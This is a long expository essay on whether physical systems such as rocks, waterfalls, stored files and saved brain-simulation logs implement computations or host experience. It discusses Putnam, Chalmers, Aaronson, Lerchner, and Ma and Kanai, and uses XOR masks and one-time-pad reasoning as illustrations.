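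An example automaton has four rules, under which A changes to B, B to A, C to D and D to A. The table shows which state each combination of clock and dial stands for.

| Dial setting | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| 2 | C | D | A | B | A |

If the dial is at 1, the rock alternates between A and B as before. C and D never occur, but there is now a fact about what the rock would do in those states. If the dial had been at 2 with the clock at 1, the rock would have been in C, and the clock would have taken it to D and then to A. Every A in the table has a B to its right, every B has an A, and the other two rules also hold. Because the clock is reliable, the cloud would not disrupt these transitions. For a larger automaton, we add a row for each state that has not yet appeared. The clock must never run out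 of new states, which Chalmers thinks is fairly realistic for physical systems that vary continuously.

So anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input, even when the counterfactuals must hold too. Chalmers attributes this to how simple these automata are. Without input, each state has only one successor, so the machine is just one or more lines of states, each ending in a loop. A clock also runs through a line of states, and a dial selects which line. He thinks such a trivial structure was never a plausible basis for a mind, because a mind must be able to continue in more than one way.

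Adding inputs and outputs only partly solves the problem. A rock with a clock and a dial does not implement an automaton that responds to inputs, because the clock ignores them. But Chalmers shows that the problem returns if we add an input memory, a simple part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, like a video camera that keeps everything it films. Because no two input histories leave the system in the same state, we can again assign each physical state to the formal state the automaton would have reached after those inputs.

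Chalmers compares two machines that always output zero. The first does nothing else, while the second does a long calculation to determine whether its input is a prime number, then outputs zero whatever the result. If the first machine is given a dial and an input memory, it implements the second, although no part of it tests whether a number is prime. By the same reasoning, two people who behave alike in all circumstances would have the same mental life as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. Putnam had argued for a similar conclusion, that computational functionalism collapses into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only behaving in certain ways.

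### States with separate parts

All these tricks treat the machine's state as a single item with no internal structure. But a computer's state consists of the states of many memory cells, and a brain's consists of the states of billions of neurones. Chalmers therefore wants each component of a computation's state mapped to its own region of the system. He calls automata whose states have components combinatorial-state automata. Their rules determine each component's next value from the input and the current values of all the components, though often only a few neighbouring components matter. The rules must hold for every combination of component values.

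A small case shows how demanding this is. Suppose the rock has a left, a middle and a right part, and each goes through its own sequence of states without affecting the others. Over eight minutes, numbered 0 to 7, we can map the states of the three parts to the three bits of the add-one counter, so that they stand for 000 in minute 0, 011 in minute 3 and 100 in minute 4. Every step of the actual run is then correct.

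Suppose the left part had been in its minute-3 state while the other two were in their minute-0 states. All three states stand for 0, so the counter is at 000 and should go to 001. But each part moves on by one minute, so the left part enters its minute-4 state, which stands for 1, and the other two enter their minute-1 states, which stand for 0 and 1. The rock has gone from 000 to 101. In a real counter, the first bit changes only when the other two are both 1, but the parts of the rock don't depend on each other in this way.

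The gas molecules described on Reducing Suffering fail in the same way. Each number had its own molecule, but assigning components to separate objects is not enough. The parts must also influence one another as the rules require.

Chalmers's new condition does not require any input, so a simulated brain with no senses could still meet it. He discusses a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brain still contains many dependencies of the form "if this neuron were in a different state, then …". These dependencies give the brain the structure that a clock and a dial lack.

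Fake implementations are still possible in principle. Suppose each component records the system's entire previous state at every step. Every component then carries a complete history, and we can map each history to the right formal value. But a system with three components grows threefold at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. For a brain, the growing system would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of simulated life. Chalmers still wants to exclude such systems. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each rule, but admits he does not know how to state this requirement precisely.

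### Does the condition rule out universal computers?

Stoica objects that this condition is incompatible with computer science because it would rule out universal computers. A universal machine can simulate every other machine, and an ordinary computer is universal apart from its limited memory. One of his examples is a universal Turing machine with only two tape symbols and 18 internal states, which can simulate machines with far more of both. Stoica argues that this would be impossible if a system could carry out a computation only when its states had the same structure as the data.

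Chalmers requires only that the hardware can be divided in some way into regions that match the parts of the simulated machine. The argument would work if he required each part to match one of the smallest parts of the hardware. A tape that uses eight symbols can be simulated on a tape that uses two, with three squares standing for each original square, and the simulated machine's internal state can occupy a separate block. Each simulated part then has its own region, and the regions affect each other in the right way when the program runs. Programmers normally lay out simulations like this, with separate variables for separate objects.

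Stoica anticipates this kind of answer and replies that we can call anything a pattern, so requiring matching structure excludes nothing. But the three-part rock had a pattern in this loose sense and still failed. The requirement excludes a great deal if the regions must be distinct and the rules must hold when we recombine their states.

He is right about a narrower point. Imagine a machine that stores two numbers, p and q, as the single number 3ᵖ × 5^q. If p is 2 and q is 1, it stores 45, which is 101101 in binary. It multiplies by three to add one to p, and by five to add one to q. The machine never makes a mistake, and it would have handled other values of p and q equally well. Yet no group of bits in 101101 stores just p or just q. By using a different prime for each cell, a machine could store an entire simulated memory in one huge number. Computer scientists would say that it was running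 the simulation, but Chalmers's strict condition implies that it isn't.

Chalmers concedes that the condition may be too strict, citing virtual memory, where the operating system moves a program's data from place to place. He suggests that in such cases the physical machine implements some complicated automaton under the strict condition, and that this automaton is in turn suitably related mathematically to the one we are interested in. For virtual memory, the relation would consist of following pointers to the data's current location.

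This accommodates universal computers, but it depends heavily on what counts as "suitable". If any mathematical relation will do at the second stage, then Putnam's trick works again, on a computer's formal states instead of a rock's physical ones. Stoica would accept that consequence, since he holds that a system implements every reinterpretation of every algorithm it implements, but a functionalist needs to limit how much the second stage may contain. Stoica claims only that structure is irrelevant to computation as computer science understands it, and allows that it may matter for minds. So someone who thinks that experience depends on structured causal patterns could agree with him and stop calling those patterns computations.

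### Aaronson's waterfall

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a way to set such a limit. His *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) replaces the rock with a waterfall. For each i from 1 to n, the laws of physics take the waterfall from a possible initial state sᵢ to its own final state tᵢ. Let σ be any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to n. If we label each sᵢ with i and each tᵢ with σ(i), the waterfall "computes" σ. The numbers could encode chess positions and good replies to them, in which case the waterfall plays chess under these labels.

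Aaronson asks us to try using the waterfall to play chess. We would need one efficient procedure to turn a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, and another to read a good move from the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedures would solve the chess problem on their own. More exactly, he conjectures that for every chess-playing algorithm that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that uses similar time and memory, in which case the waterfall was not playing chess.

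A critic might object that he excluded the mapping he dislikes by assuming a "reasonable" encoding of the waterfall's states. He answers that every computational problem involves a commitment about encodings. If people always wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring would be trivial, but we would learn nothing from this about how hard factoring is. Similarly, a description of the waterfall whose encoding already required solving chess problems would no longer describe just a waterfall.

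One difficulty is that the test's result depends on who uses it. A grandmaster might find good moves as easily without a cheap chess computer as with it, but the chess computer still plays chess. Aaronson deals with this by borrowing from complexity theory, where a similar difficulty arises for the class P, the problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size (polynomial time). The hardest problems in P could be defined as those whose solution would help solve all the others. But if the algorithm that translates another problem into one of these may itself use polynomial time, it can solve that other problem directly, so every problem in P counts as one of the hardest. Theorists avoid this by limiting the translating algorithm, for instance to a working memory of only about log n bits for an input of n bits. Aaronson concludes that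 a claimed equivalence between playing chess and simulating a waterfall is meaningful only if the translation works within a model of computation too weak to do either job.

To read the traffic light from the rock, a decoder needs one list of when the rock was in each state and another of the light's colour at each minute. The second list is already the complete run of the traffic light, so a wristwatch would work as well as the rock. For a simulated brain, the decoder would have to contain the whole run or produce it by performing the simulation. It would then be reasonable to attribute any experience to that simulation, wherever it took place, rather than to the rock.

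Aaronson's central claim about the waterfall is a conjecture, and proving it would depend on details of the physics of waterfalls. The mathematics behind the test applies to problems that come in endlessly many sizes, such as chess on an n by n board. Chess on the ordinary board is a single finite problem, and as Aaronson notes in another context, perfect play would take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which counts as a constant. A single run of a particular brain simulation is also finite, so complexity theory can provide a good rule of thumb about it, but not a definite answer.

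Aaronson's test has a more basic problem when applied to experience. He introduces it by supposing that "we actually wanted to use a waterfall to help us calculate chess moves". How much work a decoder must do is a mathematical fact, independent of anyone's tastes, but it is a fact about how useful the system would be to someone who wanted the result. A paralysed patient may be in pain while her doctors can measure only a few scrambled signals from her brain. If they would need to simulate most of her brain to interpret the signals, the signals would be nearly useless to them, but she would still be in pain.

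A defender of Aaronson could say that the doctors are using the wrong decoder, and that a simple one must exist because someone with full access to the brain could translate it neurone by neurone. That is probably true, but the translation is simple because of how the neurones affect one another, which they did before anyone wanted a translation. Ease of decoding then seems to be a sign of the causal pattern that Chalmers requires. It may be a reliable sign in most cases, even if experience doesn't depend on it. The two criteria give the same result for the rock, but they could give different results for a system that has the right causal pattern under a decoding that is very hard to compute.

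Engineers have their own reasons to prefer a criterion based on use, which is the right kind for a device that somebody hopes to build. *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) treats Putnam's theorem as a challenge to people who try to compute with physical systems other than ordinary computers. If every system implements every automaton, there is no point in looking for a good system. The article looks for an algorithm that would identify the automata a system "naturally" implements, emphasizing whether anyone could use the system for the computation in practice.

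### The readings that remain

If every mapping counts, computational functionalism could not explain why anyone is in pain. The rock would be in agony under one mapping and contented under another, and so would a brain. The computation in a person's brain could not account for their pain, because the same computation would also be present in their pillow and the wall. Ma and Kanai accept that this refutes any functionalism that lets the interpreter choose the mapping freely. They answer, in the spirit of Chalmers, that a single sequence of physical states leaves its interpretation open, but a mechanism consists of a space of possible sequences, which constrains the descriptions that fit it.

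Many systems still count as computing under this constraint. Reducing Suffering gives the example of an automaton that goes from one state to a second and stays there. Any physical process implements it, because we can call everything before some moment the first state and everything afterwards the second. *Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?* argues that we should accept the counterfactual account of computation "pancomputationalist warts and all", even though it implies that many natural systems, perhaps including the solar system, compute something. This is much less worrying than Putnam's theorem, because a solar system that computes its own orbits does not thereby compute anyone's experience of pain.

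The trivial readings are harmless because no functionalist thinks that a two-state automaton is enough for a mind. Several complex readings of one system, such as a large machine built from three-level gates, are harder to dismiss. Shagrir argues that the theories of implementation designed to block Putnam's and Searle's arguments all allow such machines. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reached a related result by varying a system's surroundings. According to Stoica's summary, he argued that any sufficiently complex system would carry out the computations of a conscious human being if we connected it to the world through a suitable interface, and that a different interface would produce a different human-like being.

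Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can host several minds. He suggests ascribing mental properties to a physical system paired with an automaton it implements, so that the same system can have a different mind under each pairing without contradiction. He applies this to Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program on paper. The man's brain implements one automaton and the marks on the paper implement another, so there may be a mind in the room that understands Chinese even though the man does not.

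On this view, we can't fully answer a question about what a machine feels until we say which automaton we mean. To conclude that each machine has exactly one mind, we would need another principle for choosing among the remaining automata, such as a preference for simpler mappings.

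## One recording read as music or as share prices

The decoder that read a traffic light from a rock needed a list that already contained the traffic light's whole run. With a stored file, we can measure how much the decoder contributes, because the file and the decoder both consist of bits. The arithmetic is simple and undisputed, but people disagree about what it implies about experience. The argument came up again in 2026 over a melody that could also be read as share prices.

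### Turning any file into any other

Suppose two text files have the same length, and one contains the word MUSIC and the other PRICE. We can compare them bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The resulting string is a mask. We apply it to a file by flipping the file's bits wherever the mask has a 1. This is the XOR function, applied to one pair of bits at a time.

In ASCII, M is 01001101 and P is 01010000. They differ in the fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth places, so the mask for this byte is 00011101. The other letters work the same way.

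| Letter | Stored byte | Mask | Byte after flipping | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 01001101 | 00011101 | 01010000 | P |
| U | 01010101 | 00000111 | 01010010 | R |
| S | 01010011 | 00011010 | 01001001 | I |
| I | 01001001 | 00001010 | 01000011 | C |
| C | 01000011 | 00000110 | 01000101 | E |

Applying the same mask to PRICE gives MUSIC again, because flipping a bit twice restores it. The mask must have a 1 wherever the two files' bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so no other mask converts one file into the other. A mask of all ones is the special case that swaps 0 and 1 throughout a memory. It turns the byte for M, 01001101 (77), into 10110010 (178).

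A mask amounts to a separate rule for each memory cell about which charge means 1. Where the mask has a 0, we keep the usual rule, and where it has a 1, we reverse it. Chips that mix true cells and anti cells already do this, but in regular blocks. The mask in the table has no regular pattern because someone worked it out from the two words.

Any file of n bits has 2ⁿ possible masks, and each turns it into a different file, so together they produce every file of that length exactly once. One mask turns a recording of rain into a recording of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony of the same length, and a different mask does the same to a blank disk. If we know only that some mask turns a file into the symphony, we therefore know nothing about the file except its length.

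The forum post *The conscious tape* proposes a natural definition of information, in which two things have the same information if an observer can translate each into the other. But with a suitable mask, an observer can translate any file into any other of the same length and back, so all files of the same length would have the same information. The post admits that the need for an observer may be a problem. The definition could work only with a limit on how much data the observer may supply.

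### A mask as long as the message

Cryptographers use masks to hide messages. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of information, worked out the theory of such ciphers at Bell Labs. The textbook chapter *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* traces the theory to a memorandum that circulated among researchers with security clearances in September 1945. Shannon published a version in 1949 as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*.

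In the method known as the one-time pad, the sender tosses a coin for every bit of the mask, applies the mask to one message, and never uses it again. Someone who has only the masked file then learns nothing about the message except its length. To see why, let c be the masked file, n bits long, and let m be any message the sender might have written. Exactly one mask turns m into c, and the coin tosses had a chance of 1/2ⁿ of producing it. So P(c | m), the probability of getting this file from that message, is 1/2ⁿ for every m. The overall probability P(c) is an average of these equal numbers, so it is also 1/2ⁿ. By Bayes' rule,

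P(m | c) = P(c | m) × P(m) / P(c) = P(m).

An eavesdropper who thought the message was 90% likely to be music and 10% likely to be share prices should still hold those probabilities after studying the file. A faster computer would not help, because trying every mask would give her every symphony and every price list of that length, with no way to tell which was the right one.

How the sender made the file is enough to settle which message she meant. It would be much stranger for an experience to depend on how the file was made, since two computer memories with identical charges could then contain different experiences because of what somebody did years earlier.

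A comment under *The conscious tape* connects this with the rock. Suppose we record a sequence of a rock's states and a sequence of a mind's states, then build a look-up table from the first to the second. The comment describes this as encrypting the mind's states with the rock's states as the one-time pad. The rock's states correspond to the random mask, and the table corresponds to the masked file. The commenter accepts that replaying the rock's states through the table would reproduce the consciousness, but locates that consciousness in the system using the table, and only while the table is in use.

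### Short keys

Everyday encryption uses a short key, perhaps 128 bits, to scramble a file of any length, and the same key unscrambles it. There are 2¹²⁸ such keys, far fewer than the number of possible long files, so we can no longer get whatever reading we like by choosing a key.

Suppose the message is English text without spaces or punctuation. Each letter has 26 possibilities, which is about 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5 bits of information. Of the roughly 2 to the power 4.7n strings of n letters, about 2 to the power 1.5n are plausible English. The fraction is 2 to the power −3.2n. If a wrong key produces what is in effect a random string, the expected number of wrong keys that produce plausible English is

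2¹²⁸ × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(128 − 3.2n).

With a 128-bit key, the expected number of wrong keys that decrypt a message into plausible English is about one at 40 letters. At 100 letters it is 2⁻¹⁹², so we can expect every wrong key to give gibberish. Shannon called the length at which the false readings run out the unicity distance. A one-time pad never reaches it, because its key grows with the message. The pad for n letters has about 4.7n bits, so the number of plausible readings is about 2^(4.7n − 3.2n), or 2^(1.5n), which is the number of plausible English messages of that length.

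Music and share prices have their own regularities, so the same reasoning applies to them with different numbers. Using a short key to find a long message in a file is good evidence that somebody put it there, but finding one is no evidence if it requires a mask as long as the file.

### How much the decoder supplies

CD-quality sound takes about 1.4 million bits per second, so a 33-minute performance of Beethoven's Fifth takes about 2.8 billion bits, or 350 megabytes. A basic program that plays it might need a few thousand bytes, and the same program can play any other recording in that format. We could use a mask to read the file as the prices at which certain shares actually traded, but the mask would also be 350 megabytes long and useless for any other file.

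A better measure of what the recording contributes is the difference in length between the shortest program that prints the prices without the recording and the shortest that prints them with access to it. This difference should be close to zero, because the recording contains almost no information about share prices, and either program would have to include a compressed copy of them. For the music, the difference is very large. A program that reproduced the performance without the file would probably need well over a hundred megabytes, so nearly all of the music comes from the file. The choice of programming language changes these figures slightly, but not enough to matter for a file this size.

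But a long decoder does not always contain the message. In a one-time pad, the mask is as random as the masked file, and neither is any use alone. Someone could make the file from the prices and an existing mask, or start with a random file and work out the mask from the prices. The bits could be identical in both cases, so they don't show which one was made to fit. From the decoder's length we can conclude only that the file alone did not determine the reading.

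Requiring a short decoder rules out readings whose content comes from the decoder itself, but it can still leave more than one reading. Williams (2024), in *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*, describes a memory holding six groups of seven bits. As rows of pixels they draw the letter N, and as ASCII characters they spell AQIECA. They can also be read as the numbers 65, 81, 73, 69, 67 and 65, or as six sets of yes/no flags. The machine then changes the same bit from 0 to 1 in every group. The N becomes bold, the letters become lower case, each number goes up by 32, and one flag in each set switches on. All four decoders are very short, and each gives a coherent reading of both the starting state and the change.

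### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines a device that steps through a fixed sequence of stable voltages. The sequence could represent a melody, such as Beethoven's Fifth, the same melody played backwards and upside down (its retrograde inversion), or a stream of share prices. If we group the voltages differently, the sequence could be "coherent noise". Lerchner argues that nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings.

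He distinguishes discretisation from alphabetisation, which people often confuse. Discretisation is a physical process, such as a transistor settling at 5 volts. Alphabetisation means treating the 5 volts as a symbol from a fixed alphabet, such as 0 and 1, and he thinks only a "mapmaker" can do it. The mapmaker has to be a living agent with experiences, because symbols stand for concepts and, in his view, concepts come from experience. An agent forms the concept of red by encountering many instances of redness and extracting what they share. An algorithm that sorts data into clusters doesn't have the concept, he says, because it finds only a location in a mathematical space.

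Functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. Lerchner thinks that physics gives rise to consciousness and consciousness to concepts, and that computation requires someone with concepts to assign the symbols. On his view, functionalism is circular because it explains this conscious "mapmaker" by computation, which already requires a mapmaker. He accepts that a machine might be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, never because of its program.

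The melody's voltages are easy to read as share prices if any prices will do. We can say that each volt is a hundred dollars, so repeated notes become repeated prices, though probably not those of any real share. To get a particular company's prices, we need a mask of the kind described above.

Lerchner starts from the standard definition of implementation, in which a mapping assigns one abstract state to each physical state. Such a mapping can turn the melody upside down, because this only renames the notes, much as exchanging 0 and 1 renames the voltages. But it cannot reverse the melody if the device uses one voltage for each note. The Fifth opens with the notes G, G, G, E flat, F, F, F, D, which backwards are D, F, F, F, E flat, G, G, G. The device's first two voltages are the same, but the first would have to stand for D and the second for F. A mapping could do this if the device also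 contained a clock, so that no complete state ever recurred, but this is Putnam's trick with the rock.

So a fixed relabelling cannot always make a running device run backwards. A file is much easier to reverse, since "start at the end" is a short and valid instruction.

Lerchner is right that a sequence of voltages doesn't determine what its symbols mean, but the same is true of a brain's signals. A recording of the nerve signals of someone in pain could also be read as a melody, and this doesn't make the pain depend on a mapmaker. Lerchner would agree, because he thinks pain comes from the brain's own physical dynamics. A functionalist can similarly answer that experience comes from a pattern of causes and effects that exists however anyone interprets the voltages.

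To block this answer, Lerchner needs to show that the mapmaker also creates the causal pattern. He points out that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event but makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages as the same. Engineers do decide this when they design a circuit. But once they have built it, the next transistor responds to both voltages in nearly the same way, whether or not anyone is present.

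Lerchner also argues that meaning has no effects in a computer. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts. This seems correct, but a neurone also fires because charged atoms cross its membrane. Lerchner answers that an experience in a living body is itself physical and so can be a cause, while the meaning of a computer's symbol exists only in the mapmaker. That is a good reason not to identify pain with the meaning of a symbol, but functionalists such as Chalmers already hold that experience depends on the causal pattern rather than on what the symbols mean.

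### What changes when someone interferes

In their June 2026 paper, Ma and Kanai accept that a melody, its reversal and a series of prices are equally good labellings of one trace. Their answer to Putnam's rock also applies here. A single trajectory doesn't settle how it should be interpreted, but a mechanism has many possible trajectories.

Beethoven's eight notes are G, G, G, E flat, F, F, F, D, and the last four repeat the first four one step lower in the scale. One machine could store all eight notes and play them in order. A second could store only the first four and work out each of the others by lowering the note four places before it by one step. Left alone, the two machines would produce the same voltages. But if someone changed the fourth note from E flat to C while they were playing, the first machine would still continue with F, F, F, D, while the second would play F, F, F, B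 flat.

The two machines produced the same original trace, but interfering with them clearly shows the difference. That difference remains however we label the voltages. If we read them as prices, the eighth price still depends on the fourth in the second machine but not in the first. The mechanism determines which values depend on which others, but not whether they represent music or prices. Those dependencies are what matter if experience depends on the causal pattern.

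Ma and Kanai turn this into two criteria for any computational property that could be relevant to consciousness. One is system-intrinsic instantiation, which requires the property to stay the same when we rename the system's variables without changing its dynamics, as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the x and y axes. A coin's being heads up fails this test, because nothing about the coin makes one side heads.

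The other criterion is causal-dynamical organisation under intervention. The system's variables must constrain one another, and changing one of them must reveal those constraints. A strip of two metals that bends when it warms up responds reliably to intervention, but it fails because it has only one variable in Ma and Kanai's simplified description. A device that replays a recording of a complex system also fails, because changing one of its intermediate states doesn't have the effects it would have had in the original. A small network whose units push one another towards stored patterns passes. Ma and Kanai offer the criteria only as necessary conditions, so they don't suggest that this network is conscious.

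They also divide the work of describing a system into three tiers, and locate Lerchner's argument in one of them.

| Tier | What has to be settled | Ma and Kanai's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Whether a voltage is a note, a price or a 1 | Arbitrary, and no experiment could show a label to be wrong |
| Partition | The system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider | A theoretical choice that experiments can count against |
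| Grain | The level of detail at which to describe the causal organisation | Fixed by the system's dynamics, once there is a partition and a criterion |

One way to choose the grain, or level of detail, is to pick the one with the highest effective information. Effective information measures how well interventions on a system's present state distinguish what it will do next.

On this account, the melody argument works only against those who tie experience to labels. Lerchner could reply that a list of permitted interventions is just another alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that renaming a voltage doesn't change the predictions, whereas choosing the wrong variables may lead someone to predict effects that don't occur.

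Their follow-up, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, shows how to group physical states without labels. For a system in state x, let bₓ(w) be the output it gives after a sequence of inputs w. Two states x and y belong together if

bₓ(w) = b_y(w) for every possible sequence w.

If no sequence of inputs would reveal a difference between 2.0 and 2.1 volts, they are the same state, regardless of what anyone decides. By itself, this rule also treats a giant look-up table as equivalent to any system with the same outputs, so the paper extends the rule to cover interventions on internal parts and measurements of them. Like Chalmers, the paper rules out matching a computation to a single recorded run after the fact, which it calls a "cheap trick".

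But the grouping depends on where we take the outputs to be. If Shagrir's gate with three voltage levels feeds a device that reacts only above 5 volts, 3 volts never has a different effect from 1 volt, so the rule groups them together. If the device reacts above 2.5 volts, the rule groups 3 volts with the high voltages instead. In each case the grouping is a physical fact about the gate and the device together, not about the gate alone. Ma and Kanai put the choice of interface in the partition tier and do not claim that anything inside a system selects its partition.

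### Does a mechanism need an observer too?

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) object that a computational description of a mechanism still requires someone to decide what its states are, where it ends and how its physical changes correspond to computational ones, and that the physical facts don't settle these matters. Evolution doesn't settle them either. It favours mechanisms that help an organism survive, but a mechanism with a single evolved role can still have several incompatible computational descriptions, just as the same gate can be described as AND or as OR. Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that fewer functions fit a logical system consistently as it becomes more complex, but add that its function still depends on the threshold between the two logical values. In Williams's example, moving the threshold between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 0.25 volts may make the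 same hardware appear to have carried out a very different computation.

In another of Bishop and Nasuto's examples, someone connects a chess program to a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. The colour of each light depends on the piece at the corresponding position on the board. Bishop and Nasuto think there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practice it belongs to. Ma and Kanai could agree that human practice determines whether the program is described as "chess" or "lights" without changing their own view, because the values in the program affect one another in the same way in both settings.

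Bishop and Nasuto also reply directly to Kanai, though to an earlier, shorter statement of his view, which used the slogan "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They agree with him that causal organisation is independent of observers. But they object that "the right organisation" names a type, meaning a class of systems with something in common, and that a mapmaker must decide which systems belong to it.

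This argument proves too much, because hydrogen atoms and living things are types as well. Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on metabolism, in which an organism continually produces and maintains its own parts, and they treat metabolism as a physical property that some systems have and others lack. If every type needed a mapmaker, metabolism would need one too. Scientists may have to discover which type matters for experience, but that doesn't mean they make it matter.

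They also object that two systems could share a causal organisation while only one of them had anything at stake in its own survival. This is a claim that experience depends on what a system physically is, which is a separate issue from observers and encodings. Ma and Kanai leave room for this claim, noting that a simulation of photosynthesis makes no glucose because glucose requires the chemistry, and that consciousness may or may not be like glucose in this respect.

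The objection about states and boundaries is harder to answer. Ma and Kanai rightly say that a partition can turn out to be wrong, but that only rules out the bad ones. Both ways of grouping the voltages in Shagrir's gate predict its behaviour correctly, so something else would have to choose between them. Ma and Kanai admit that different criteria for the right grain can select different grains in one system, and they leave the choice of criterion to a future theory of consciousness. So Bishop and Nasuto have found a real gap, but it is much smaller than the one Lerchner claimed. A mechanism may have several causal patterns, all of them really present in it, whereas a trace of n bits has 2ⁿ readings under masks alone, and somebody would have to supply nearly all of them.

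### A file on its own

The bits in a file, like the entries in a log, don't depend on one another, so the file fails the criterion about intervention.

The criterion about renaming gives an even stronger result. A stored file, like a machine that is switched off, follows the rule F(s) = s, which means nothing changes, and the rule stays the same under any mask. A property that depends only on the file's dynamics must therefore survive every mask. But masks can turn any file into any other of the same length, so only properties shared by all files of that length survive. Being a recording of Beethoven isn't one of them, and containing one experience rather than another wouldn't be either.

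Connecting a player makes the loudspeaker's movements depend on the file, since a different bit would have made the loudspeaker move differently. But one moment of the music still doesn't depend on the moment before. If we connect the file to a trader's screen instead, the display depends on the file, and the mechanism is again in the equipment rather than the file.

Lerchner, Bishop and Nasuto would also deny that the file has experience, but on the grounds that it lacks the right physical dynamics. So both sides should agree that a file has no experience, even though they disagree about computers. Someone who thinks a file can contain an experience has to reject the demand for a mechanism and find the answer in the stored pattern itself.

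A decoder that turns the recording of the Fifth into the performance has to supply far less information than one that turns it into a list of real share prices, and nobody chose that difference. By this measure, the file is far from being equally a recording of everything. But the measure doesn't settle whether to read the file from the beginning or from the end, because both instructions are equally short. The states of a running machine have a direction because earlier ones cause later ones, whereas the notes in a file are all present at once.

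## A brain simulation saved on a disk that nobody runs

A log of a simulated brain is a file, like a recording of Beethoven, so if experience requires a mechanism, neither one has experiences. But many people find the log harder to dismiss, because the simulation that produced it may have had a mind. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* reaches the log through a series of steps that each seem to change very little.

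### From a run to scattered disks

The starting point is a simulation of a mind and its surroundings, with no inputs or outputs. It is a cellular automaton, a three-dimensional grid of cells that all update together by the same simple rule. Each complete state of the grid is called a frame. Running the simulation for ten minutes at 10,000 frames a second produces six million frames.

In the first scenario, the processor works out each frame from the one before. Anyone who accepts computational functionalism should expect an experience, even if the simulation runs slowly, because the simulated surroundings slow down with the mind. In the second, the computer has saved every frame to a disk during the run and now loads them back into working memory one at a time. The memory goes through the same states for the same lengths of time, but the processor no longer works out each frame from the one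 before. In the third, all six million frames stay on the disk and nobody loads them. In the fourth, each frame has its own disk, and the disks move apart until they are in different galaxies.

| Scenario | When the frames exist | Where frame 501 comes from | What altering frame 500 does to frame 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | One after another | Frame 500 and the rule | Usually changes it |
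| Replayed | One after another | A copy on the disk | Nothing |
| Left on one disk | All at once | The earlier run | Nothing |
| Scattered over many disks | All at once | The earlier run | Nothing |

In the second scenario the frames stop depending on one another, and in the third they also stop following one another in time. Both features are already gone by the fourth. Someone who accepts that there is a mind on one disk, but not on disks in different galaxies, therefore has to explain why distance matters between frames that were already not affecting one another.

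The post's author tentatively thinks that the replay would be conscious, since the working memory goes through identical states, and sees no life force that a memory chip has and a hard disk lacks. But this intuition doesn't extend to the static disk, and the author has no explanation that seems satisfactory. One possible explanation is that the saved frames leave out the work of applying the rule. But we could also record the state of every transistor while the processor does that work. No state in this far larger log would produce the next, so recording more detail doesn't help.

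### Result or process

Phil Goetz's *The conscious tape* poses a dilemma, based on the same unease, for people who think the mind is computational. It begins with the philosopher William Rapaport's definition of computationalism as the view that cognition is computable, which he distinguishes from the view that cognition is computation.

If experience is the output of a computation, any algorithm on any machine that produces that output also produces the experience. We can write the output on a tape, so whatever is conscious then seems to be on the tape, even though nothing happens there.

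If experience is the process instead, two algorithms with the same output might differ in whether they give rise to experience. Goetz thinks no computational analysis could show such a difference, because it would cover only outputs and internal representations, and both could be stored on the tape. We could also compare the processes by their running time or waste heat. Goetz jokes that Windows Vista would be conscious if a long running time were enough, and he finds it hard to believe that consciousness is a pattern of waste heat.

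The second half of the dilemma relies on a narrow idea of computational analysis. Computability theory is about which functions can be computed, but much of computer science is about how machines compute them. Two programs can sort the same list by quite different steps. Similarly, Chalmers's two machines both always output zero, but only one of them tests for primes. So a functionalist can choose the process without giving up on computation.

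Goetz could answer that the tape can record the steps too, and one commenter accepts this. The commenter had thought that a tape with only a small end result, such as a chess computer's move, was too meagre to hold a mind. A tape with the whole history of the computation seems rich enough, because we would trace a thought through the log in essentially the same way as through the running machine. Another commenter replies that a full debug trace of a program isn't the program. The log and the run match state for state only if we ignore how each state causes the next, which is what functionalists such as Chalmers care about.

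The appeal to equal information may also commit its supporters to a conclusion they don't want. A third commenter points out that the starting state of a deterministic machine without inputs, together with the number N, is enough to specify state N. The first frame, the rule and a counter therefore contain as much information as all six million frames, which raises the question of whether starting the counter would be enough to make the machine run. The reply compares the machine to a comatose patient, whose later states we could describe in the same way, although nobody would start a stopwatch and say that the patient was well. If information were enough for experience, the first frame and the rule would be enough, even if no computer had ever worked out the second frame.

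### A table that nobody consults

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson considers a different static object, a gigantic lookup table that lists your brain's response to every sequence of stimuli your senses could receive. He asks whether anyone would need to consult the table for it to bring about your consciousness, and why it couldn't do so "just by sitting there doing nothing".

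The table would be larger than the observable universe. Even if your senses received only one bit at each step, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences after 300 steps. That is about 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

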